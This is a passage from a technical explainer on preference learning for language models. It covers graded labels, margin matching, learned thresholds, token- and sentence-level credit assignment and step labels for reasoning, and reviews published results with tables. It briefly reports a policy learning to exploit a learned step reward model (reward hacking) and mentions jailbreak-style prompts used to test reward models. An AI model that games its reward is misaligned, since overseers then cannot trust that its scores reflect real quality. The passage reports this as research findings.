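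The target is also relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the gap has to be large enough to overcome the reference model's own ranking. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one, a shift of 5 towards the chosen response still leaves the rejected one about 20 times as probable.

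### Strong preferences and divided raters

If 80% of raters choose A, all of them may find A slightly better but judge with some noise, or 80% may mildly prefer A while the other 20% strongly prefer B. The binary labels are the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same reward gap of 1.39.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. With invented values for each group, the problem looks like this:

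| Answer | Value to high-income users (80%) | Value to low-income users (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Explains the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

Explaining the grant has the higher average value but loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the explanation out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A model fitted to numerical scores by least squares can recover that ranking, because its predictions converge on the average score.

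This is a good theoretical reason to collect degrees of preference, but it depends on a score of 10 meaning the same thing to different people. Averaging scores also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

They also proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three to two, so its average is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C every time, so its average is (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this to a known fault of Borda voting, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

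Binary labels lose less when raters disagree about equally on every response. If their differences act like the same random noise on each one, the reward model still ranks responses by average value. The ranking can depart from average value when raters disagree much more about some responses than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method for detecting such divisions needs only binary labels. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, response A has a mean score μ_A and a spread σ_A, and

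P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, this gives 92% when both spreads are 0.5 but only 64% when both are 2.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around safety training. The best version of their method lowered this to 13.4% by judging each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Accuracy on helpfulness pairs fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this pessimistic scoring, the same model scored the harmful response higher on 32.1% of the prompts, which was worse than the ordinary model.

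### Matching the margin

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, used graded labels to give each pair its own target. If m is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, the target probability is

t = σ(γm)

where γ sets how quickly a difference in quality turns into certainty. The loss becomes

loss = −t log σ(gap) − (1 − t) log σ(−gap)

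In RLHF, the gap is the difference between the reward model's two scores. In DPO, it is the difference between the implicit rewards. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − t, so training widens the gap until it reaches γm and narrows it beyond that point. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1:

| Difference in quality | Target probability | Target reward gap | Target log-ratio gap in DPO | Push at the start of training |
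|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 3 | 30 | 0.45 |
| Binary label | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.50 |

At the start of training, a pair that differs by one point pushes the two rewards apart about a quarter as strongly as a pair that differs by six. A tie can also be useful, because it pulls the two rewards back together if they have drifted apart.

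Kim and colleagues took m, the degree of preference, from two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10, and m was the difference between two answers' scores. In SHP, a dataset of answers to Reddit posts, they based m on the answers' net votes. The table shows scores on MT-bench, a chat benchmark in which GPT-4 marks answers out of ten.

| Model | Source of degree | Before preference training | DPO | Margin matching |
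|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | GPT-4 scores | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4 scores | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 scores | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B | Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

With GPT-4's scores, margin matching barely beat DPO, and the two were practically tied for the 2B model. The gain was much larger with Reddit votes. DPO made the 7B model worse than it was before preference training, while margin matching improved it. The team had sampled Reddit pairs evenly across differences in votes, so many pairs had similar vote counts, but DPO treated the preference in each of them as certain.

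The team also tried simpler remedies on the 7B model with GPT-4's scores. Label smoothing, which lowers every target by the same amount, gave 7.12, and IPO gave 6.50. Both are below DPO's 7.40, which suggests that softer or bounded targets don't help unless they vary with the pair.

Another of their tests makes the small differences hard to trust. Removing the 6% of pairs that GPT-4 had scored equally lowered DPO's result from 7.40 to 6.93. The labels on those pairs contained almost no information about quality, so a real effect of that size would be surprising. If the drop was mostly random variation between runs, margin matching's lead of 0.13 could be random too. The lead of 0.74 on Reddit votes is harder to explain this way.

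Other evidence also suggests that finite targets limit overfitting. During a third pass through the GPT-4-scored data, DPO's implicit reward gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell. Under margin matching, the gaps stayed moderate and the score kept rising.

Reward models showed a similar pattern. When the team used them to pick the best of n answers, results peaked at n = 64 with ordinary reward models but kept improving up to n = 256 with margin-matched ones. The margin-matched 7B reward model also ranked answers slightly more accurately on the RewardBench benchmark (74.6% against 73.3%), but it was less accurate on reasoning (64.1% against 70.2%).

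### Why finer labels should need less data

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the same kind of loss but treat the label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the response. If "slightly better" stands for 75%, the target is 0.75. They assume only that the labels are right on average, even if individual raters are wrong.

Suppose 80% of people would prefer A. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. Now suppose raters can also choose "the same", which counts as 0.5. If 60% of labels are 1 and 40% are 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. Matching that variance would require averaging nearly three binary labels on the same pair.

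Liu and colleagues proved that, under their assumption, finer labels leave the expected loss unchanged but lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. The lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model may do on new data, for both reward models and DPO.

To test the theory, they took probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model and used them to simulate labels of different fineness. They then trained small reward models on each kind and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

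| Label | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a middle option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were less than a percentage point, so finer labels mainly helped on unfamiliar data. But the simulated labels were right on average by design, so the experiment doesn't show whether human labels would work as well.

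### Margins, multipliers and learned thresholds

Developers were collecting degrees of preference before either of these papers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three earlier ways of using them in a reward model. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". HelpSteer2-Preference multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference. The third approach sets a fixed soft target for each level, such as 0.95 or 0.75, and so resembles margin matching. In 2024, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset, which applies the margin idea to implicit rewards.

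These methods can treat the same pair very differently. The table shows how strongly each would widen a reward gap that has already reached 1.5:

| Method | "Slightly better" | "Significantly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Binary loss | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Loss multiplied by 1 or 3 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Soft target of 0.75 or 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.13 |

Margins and multipliers give strong preferences more weight, but they don't set a finite target for the gap between the two responses' rewards. Even for a slight preference, a margin widens the gap more strongly than the binary loss does. Only the soft target narrows the gap when it is too wide for a slight preference. Methods that use the same graded labels can therefore succeed or fail for different reasons.

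All of these methods need someone to choose the margins, multipliers or targets. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn thresholds that divide the reward gap into levels. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A pair with a reward gap of 2 has a σ(2 − 3) = 27% chance of being labelled "significantly better". The chance of at least "better" is σ(2 − 1.5) = 62%, so the chance of exactly "better" is 62% − 27% = 35%. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the raters' labels as probable as possible.

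They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people rated the strength of their preferences on a seven-point scale. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy, with the best result in each row in bold.

| Starting model and data | Margin | Multiplied loss | Soft target | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | **84.3%** |
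| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | **80.0%** | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 78.1% | **80.7%** | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | **80.7%** |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | **75.6%** | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | **76.4%** |

Learned thresholds did best overall, but they led in only three of the six cases, and the ranking of the other methods varied by model. The comparison also lacks a reward model trained on plain binary labels. Afsharrad and colleagues report results for one separately, using Llama on HelpSteer2, where it made 433 errors on RewardBench, compared with 282 for learned thresholds.

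In another test, they shifted labels by one level. Even with every label shifted, average accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They see this as a strength, because learned thresholds can adjust for a consistent bias. But it may also mean that the exact level matters little, which would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that most of the gain came from adding a single middle option.

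### Filtering with degrees

Graded labels can also help developers choose which pairs to train on. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3 but merged the top two and discarded pairs from the bottom two.

The evidence on filtering is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, dropping close pairs could help with Reddit votes but gave worse results with GPT-4's scores at every cut-off they tried. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) filters prompts instead. It proves that a prompt can produce only small DPO updates if preferences vary little between pairs of responses, so it keeps the prompts where they vary most. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts by this measure gave a better model than training on all of them.

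### A 2026 test with human ratings

Most of the experiments so far took the degree of preference from votes or models, or tested only reward models. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained policies on human ratings of preference strength from HelpSteer3. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, judged the policies' answers to 800 prompts. The table shows how often each policy beat one trained with plain DPO.

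| Method | Uses strength ratings | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with fixed margins | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| DPO with an offset | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin matching | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| SimPO | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Khorasani and colleagues' method | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The three simple methods that use strength ratings brought small gains at best. For margin matching on the 8B model, the 95% confidence interval ran from 42.4% to 49.2%, so the sample of prompts alone doesn't explain why it did worse than DPO. SimPO, which ignores strength ratings, beat all three on the larger model.

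Khorasani and colleagues' method adds two things to a fixed margin. Like SimPO, it divides each response's log-ratio by its length. It also learns a scale q for each prompt, because people may judge answers to some prompts less consistently than others. The quantity inside the sigmoid becomes

(reward gap − margin) / q

A larger q makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap has reached the margin. To learn the scale, the team trained five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and compared each policy's reward gaps on the remaining fifth with the human margins. Prompts where the gap fell short of the margin tended to get a larger q.

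The scale seems to account for much of the improvement. With q fixed at 1, the 8B model beat DPO only 56.6% of the time, close to the result for fixed margins. On AlpacaEval, with a different judge (GPT-4.1) and a correction for length, the full method scored 21.6%, the version with q fixed at 1 scored 17.8%, and DPO scored 16.4%.

It isn't clear that q measures disagreement among raters, since it could also reflect other errors by the auxiliary policies. Training those policies also takes more computation. The results come from a single random seed, and the team did not fully retune the competing methods. Margin matching might do better with a γ chosen for these ratings, but its earlier success on Reddit votes doesn't automatically carry over to human ratings.

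### What does the degree measure?

Graded labels help only if the strength of preference they record contains reliable information. Khorasani and colleagues checked this on HelpSteer3 by hiding one rater's judgement of a pair and predicting it from the others. The hidden rater agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when they all slightly preferred the same response and 100% of the time when they all strongly preferred it, so strength does predict agreement.

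However, the same result suggests that a preference can be slight without being uncertain. A target of 0.62 implies that 38% of raters would choose the other answer, but here fewer than 4% did. Agreement was this high partly because the test included only cases where the other raters agreed. Still, people can be almost unanimous that an answer is slightly better, so a single number cannot represent both the size of a difference and the share of people who see it. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. That would make the labels easier to interpret, but they would record expected agreement instead of the strength of the preference.

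Raters also use scales differently, and one person's "slightly better" may be another's "significantly better". This problem was one reason researchers collected comparisons instead of scores. A single set of learned thresholds can correct for a habit that all raters share, but not for differences between raters.

Vote counts have a different problem, because they depend on how many people saw the answers. Suppose 60% of voters approve of one answer and 55% of another. After 100 votes on each, the net scores are +20 and +10, a gap of 10. After 1,000 votes on each, the gap is 100, although opinion hasn't changed. Margin matching would treat the larger gap as a sign of a much stronger preference. More votes give better evidence of which answer people prefer, but they don't show that the difference in quality is larger.

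Scores from a model are cheap and use one consistent scale, but they contain that model's errors and biases. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, its scores will make the preference for long answers look stronger as well as more common. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 both to score the UltraFeedback answers and to evaluate the final models, so their results there partly measure how well a model learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

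Even a perfectly reliable graded label would solve only part of the problem in the Apollo example. If the rater marked B as one point better, margin matching would reduce the initial push against A to about a quarter of DPO's, but it would still push against A's 19 true sentences as well as the false one.

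## Does it help to mark which parts of an answer are good or bad?

Marking the false sentence in the Apollo answer would show where the error is, which a binary or graded label for the whole answer cannot do. Such marks have improved models in several experiments, but the gains are often small, and some come from better training responses rather than from locating the errors. For reasoning tasks, researchers once had high hopes for labels on individual steps, but developers now rely mainly on checking final answers.

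### The credit-assignment problem

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each part of a response contributed to its score. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives one score to a response that may be hundreds of tokens long, and training has to spread that score over all of them.

Suppose the first sentence of a three-sentence answer is false. The reward model gives 1 to a correct answer and −1 to one with an error, and PPO's value model predicts 1 at every token. Each token's advantage (the reward that follows minus the prediction) is then −1 − 1 = −2.

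Now suppose each sentence gets a reward when it ends, +1 if true and −1 if false, and the value model predicts +1 for every sentence not yet finished. For tokens in the first sentence, the remaining rewards sum to −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 and the prediction is 3, so the advantage is again −2. The remaining rewards and the prediction are both 2 for the second sentence and both 1 for the third, so the advantage is 0 in each.

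| Advantage of each token | Sentence 1 (false) | Sentence 2 (true) | Sentence 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the answer | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| One reward per sentence | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A good enough value model could produce the second row from a single score. It would have to detect the error as soon as the first sentence ended and lower its prediction from 1 to −1, having learned to detect errors from final scores alone. GRPO has no value model, so it cannot use a single score to treat the sentences differently.

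DPO has no separate rewards to place, so marks usually enter its loss as weights. In place of the rejected response's log-ratio, the loss uses

sum over tokens of wₜ × log(π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens))

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary DPO. In the Apollo example, giving the 20 tokens of the false sentence a weight of 1 and the other 380 a weight of 0 would stop training from directly lowering the probabilities of the true sentences. Those probabilities could still change, because they depend on the same parameters as the false sentence's.

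### Marked errors and several reward models

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested marked errors on a task where a model answers questions from supplied passages. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model by current standards, on 1,000 examples. Annotators then marked the errors in its answers to about 2,800 further questions. The team trained a separate reward model for each type of error:

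| Type of error | Unit scored | Weight in the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 0.3 | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 | 70.9% |

The first two reward models return −1 for each unit they classify as faulty and +1 for each one they don't. The reward model for missing information scores the whole answer, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. An ordinary reward model trained on overall preferences ranked only 57.2% of pairs correctly, which suggests that overall quality was harder to judge than a specific fault.

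PPO receives each reward, multiplied by its weight, at the last token of the unit it applies to. A relevant but false sentence therefore gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at its last token.

Human annotators compared answers to 200 test questions from the policy trained on marked errors and from one trained by ordinary RLHF. The policy trained on marked errors made fewer factual and relevance errors. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Ordinary RLHF had also reduced factual errors, but its answers were more often irrelevant or repetitive than the starting model's. Overall, annotators preferred the policy trained on marked errors on 61 questions (30.5%) and the ordinary RLHF policy on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

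Annotators took roughly six minutes per question, whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers, so marking took longer per answer. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. They also agreed more about specific errors than about which of two answers was better.

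This comparison changed two things at once, because the feedback both located the errors and separated them by type. Wu and colleagues tested location alone in another experiment, on reducing toxic language. An existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward for GPT-2, either once at the end or after each sentence. The reward for a sentence was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity of the text so far. If toxicity is 0.1 after one sentence and 0.6 after two, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.5. They add up to −0.6, and ranking complete answers by this total gives exactly the same order as the single score.

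Even so, the sentence rewards worked much better. The team sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. This average fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards, but only to 0.130 with a single reward. The text also stayed more fluent with sentence rewards. Placing the same total reward closer to its cause can help training find a better policy. However, the continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show how large the benefit is for long answers.

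Separate reward models also let developers control trade-offs. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 in the question-answering task, the average answer shrank from about 110 tokens to 75, and the share of sentences that the factual reward model accepted fell from 86% to 76%. Removing the relevance reward made the policy copy long stretches of the passages. Developers have to choose these weights, and another task may involve different types of error and need new reward models.

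### Edits as labels

An edit also shows where a fault is, and it supplies the correction. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 2 improve rejected responses while changing as little as possible. They then used each edited response as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one.

Their reward model scores every token, and a response's score is the average of its token scores. If an edit changes "1968" to "1969" and the other tokens keep the same scores, those scores cancel when the loss subtracts one average from the other. The model can then fit the preference for the edited answer only by scoring "1969" above "1968". In practice, the tokens after an edit can get different scores because they follow different text, and an edit that changes the answer's length prevents exact cancellation.

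The team trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and had Claude compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, one score per response | 46.5% |
| Edited pairs, one score per response | 51.2% |
| Edited pairs, one score per token | 51.6% |

The full method gained 5.1 points, but 4.7 of them came from the edited pairs. Token-level scores added the other 0.4, well within the margin of error of about 1.8 points on each result, but they halved the time PPO took to reach its best performance, from four hours to two. The gain from editing may be smaller than it looks, because the 46.5% figure came from an earlier paper and the same family of models both edited the responses and judged the answers.

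Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, used edits without a reward model. They collected poor responses from Alpaca-7B and asked ChatGPT to revise them with the help of a good reference answer. Their method, FIGA, compares the two versions word by word. It raises the log-probability of tokens that the revision added or substituted, with a weight of 1, and lowers that of tokens it removed or replaced, with a weight of 0.5. Unchanged tokens get a weight of 0.

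FIGA averaged 34.9 over seven measures, compared with 31.7 for the starting model and 32.7 for DPO. Almost half of its lead over DPO came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. The edited responses mattered here too. Training on the reference answers instead of ChatGPT's light revisions lowered the average to 31.1. A light revision stays close to what the model would have written, which may make it easier to learn from. Removing the penalty on bad tokens lowered the average by only 0.7 points, so FIGA's advantage came mostly from reinforcing the corrections.

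### Splitting the DPO loss by sentence

*2D-DPO* applies sentence scores to DPO itself. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, had GPT-4o score every sentence in a dataset of response pairs for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They combined the five scores into one weight per sentence. Training then matches the best sentences of the chosen response with the worst sentences of the rejected one, using as many sentences as the shorter response has. For each matched pair, the loss is

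−log σ(β × [r₊ × L₊ − r₋ × L₋])

where L₊ and L₋ are the log-ratios of the two sentences, each summed over the sentence's tokens, and r₊ and r₋ are their weights. If L₊ is 2, L₋ is −3, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1, the loss is 0.47, the same as in the earlier example of a DPO update. Lowering r₋ to 0.2 raises the loss to 0.57 but cuts the push against the rejected sentence to less than a quarter.

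The team trained two models that had already been extensively instruction-tuned. A version called 1D-DPO used only the helpfulness scores, so it distinguished good sentences from bad ones but did not separate the five qualities.

| Model and method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, before training | 25.1% | 30.7% | 7.31 |
| DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 7.28 |
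| 1D-DPO | 29.8% | 31.1% | 7.31 |
| 2D-DPO | 30.3% | 31.5% | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 25.4% | 27.1% | 7.25 |
| DPO | 25.9% | 31.7% | 7.20 |
| 1D-DPO | 26.7% | 31.8% | 7.34 |
| 2D-DPO | 27.0% | 32.1% | 7.44 |

2D-DPO came first on every benchmark for both models, which is some evidence of a real effect. But it led DPO on Arena-Hard by about one point, and each result had a confidence interval of about two points either way. 2D-DPO also used judgements from GPT-4o that the DPO runs did not have, and another GPT-4 model judged the answers. The results therefore don't show whether sentence labels from people would help as much.

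Weighting tokens differently also breaks the step in DPO's derivation where the normalising constants cancel. *Se-DPO* (2026) treats a token's weight as a change in the strength of its KL penalty, so a larger weight lets the policy move further from the reference model at that token. Each position then has its own normalising constant, which depends on the preceding text. Because the two responses differ, these constants generally don't cancel. A weighted loss can still work well, but it no longer follows exactly from the RLHF objective.

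Some methods with "token-level" in their names still use only labels for whole responses. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps ordinary binary pairs and adds a term to the loss based on the KL divergence at each token. The term mainly stops the policy from drifting too far on rejected responses, and it contains no information about which tokens were good. On HH-RLHF, adding it raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.3% and made the model's answers more varied. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, this method scored below DPO on Arena-Hard with both models.

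### Does ordinary DPO already assign credit by token?

There is an argument that DPO doesn't need marked tokens. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a DPO-trained policy already gives every token an implicit reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, proved that at the best policy this token reward equals

r(token) + V(after the token) − V(before the token)

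where V is the value of the text so far, assuming that the best policy writes the rest. In other words, it measures how much the token improved the response's prospects. Over a complete response, the V terms cancel except for the value of the prompt, which is the same for both responses. DPO can therefore represent the preferences produced by any set of token rewards, even though its labels concern whole responses.

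As evidence that this happens in practice, Rafailov and colleagues gave a DPO-trained model two summaries of a Reddit post about a job offer, one accurate and one in which they had changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. The implicit rewards differed mainly at the altered words. This is encouraging, but they picked the example by hand, and they call for larger tests.

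Despite the proof, training may not find the right token rewards in practice, because the labels only constrain totals and many different token rewards add up to the same total. Whether it finds them depends on how much the pairs vary and on how the network generalises.

Other researchers have found that DPO assigns credit to tokens less accurately. When Li and colleagues coloured the tokens of a sample response by implicit reward, DPO gave high rewards to some bad tokens and missed some good ones, though this is also a single example. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a broader pattern, in which DPO changed the probabilities of a small share of tokens far more than the rest. The token whose probability it lowered most was the one that ends a response, so part of what DPO learned was to keep writing. With a weaker KL constraint, the effect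 grew and the answers got longer.

A more direct test is to train with and without token weights on the same pairs. If ordinary DPO already assigned credit well, the weights should add nothing. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and about 209,000 pairs. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks in maths, reasoning, programming and question answering:

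| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 |
| DPO | 41.02 |
| AAO | 40.52 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 |

Two of three earlier ways of weighting tokens (AAO, TI-DPO and TIS-DPO) did worse than weighting all tokens equally. GAW-PO beat DPO by about one point on average but scored 3.5 points lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

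GAW-PO computes its token weights from gradients, so it needs no extra labels. It aims to reduce likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the chosen response. Whether this happens depends on |a|² − a · b, where a and b are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The rejected gradient b is a sum over tokens, and some tokens contribute more than others to the fall in probability. GAW-PO gives those tokens less weight.

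Suppose |a|² is 1 and the rejected response has two tokens, whose gradients have dot products of 4 and −2 with a. Under DPO, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − (4 − 2) = −1, so it falls. GAW-PO divides each dot product by the largest absolute value, 4, and gives the tokens weights of σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(0.5) = 0.62. The change becomes proportional to 1 − (0.27 × 4 − 0.62 × 2), or about +1.2, so the chosen response becomes more probable. The actual method also compares each token's gradient with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset, and lowers the token's weight if its gradient matches either that average or a.

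The weights mattered much more when the KL constraint was loose (low β). DPO did best with β at about 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82, at 0.002, and this was higher than DPO's best. Random weights and uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so the benefit did not come only from pushing less hard against rejected responses. DPO's own credit assignment was therefore good enough only when the KL constraint was tighter. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but developers can reuse the weights.

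### Labels on reasoning steps

A worked solution to a maths problem divides into steps, and one wrong step can invalidate the rest. *Outcome supervision* labels only the final answer, while *process supervision* labels each step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer alone, using school maths problems. Both gave similar error rates on final answers, and outcome labels were much cheaper. But a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and reducing those cases required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Among correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4% in the paper's best system.

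*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a larger benefit on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model. Reward models then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The two had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Neither experiment trained a policy against the reward models, so they don't show what would happen when a policy could exploit the scores.

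Step-DPO, from 2024, applies step labels to DPO. According to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), it finds the first wrong step in a solution and trains the model to prefer a correct step to the wrong one. Everything before that step becomes part of the prompt, so training doesn't penalise the correct early steps for belonging to a failed solution, as standard DPO would. Both candidate steps follow the same text, so the normalising constants still cancel, which they generally don't when tokens have different weights. Full-Step-DPO uses a reward model's scores to weight every step, including those after the first mistake.

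Human step labels are slow to collect, so researchers now mostly generate them automatically. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that use stronger language models to find errors, and others that search over many possible continuations. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels steps by sampling at least eight completions from each one and checking whether they reach the correct answer. If six of eight completions succeed from just before a step but only one of eight from just after it, the estimated chance of success has dropped from 75% to 12.5%, so the step was probably a mistake. These labels are noisy because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one.

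The size of the drop is the step's advantage, the same quantity that PPO estimates for each token. *GPO* (2025) proves that training on pairs of steps ranked by advantage is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that reinforces each step according to its advantage. In its experiments, selecting the critical steps and training on them with DPO beat ordinary DPO in all seven reported comparisons, by 1 to 7 points.

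### The case against step labels

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling does not scale. Once a learned reward model scored the steps, the policy learned to exploit it, and retraining the reward model took more computation. The paper still describes such models as useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. For large-scale reinforcement learning, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a required format, both of which a program can check.

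DeepSeek's result shows only that one capable team could not get enough benefit from step rewards to justify using them, and its report gives little detail on what the team tried. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) made the failure less surprising when they proved, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, that learning from outcome labels need not be much harder statistically than learning from step labels. If the data cover the relevant solutions well enough, learning from outcome labels increases the number of examples needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

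The number of possible solutions grows exponentially with length, which is why step labels seem as if they must be far better. With two options at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ solutions. Under its assumptions, the proof rules out needing that many times more examples without step labels, but the increase could still be large. A factor equal to the number of steps would mean 50 times as many examples. The proof also concerns how many labels are needed in principle and doesn't guarantee that PPO or GRPO will use them efficiently. In Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the same total reward worked better in smaller pieces, which shows that the timing of rewards can still matter in practice.

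Jia and colleagues also proved that if developers can check final answers and sample completions, the advantage of any policy can serve as a process reward. Developers can then derive step labels from outcome labels with extra computation. The sampling methods above already work this way, so they spread the information in the final answers across the steps but don't add new human judgement of the reasoning.

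As of 2026, step labels are still used but no longer look necessary for strong reasoning. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes structured reasoning emerging in models rewarded only for verifiable answers, and the Olmo 3 and Nemotron recipes rely largely on checkable outcomes to train reasoning. The survey also reports that step-level preferences produce more faithful reasoning than training on final answers only.

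Researchers are still working on credit assignment under outcome rewards, because a failed solution may contain many good steps. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a recent method, NTHR, that reduces GRPO's penalty on useful tokens in incorrect responses. Researchers are also applying step labels to agents, which may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes a method that changes individual actions to find which caused a failure, then turns the mistake and its correction into a preference pair.

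### When finer labels made models worse
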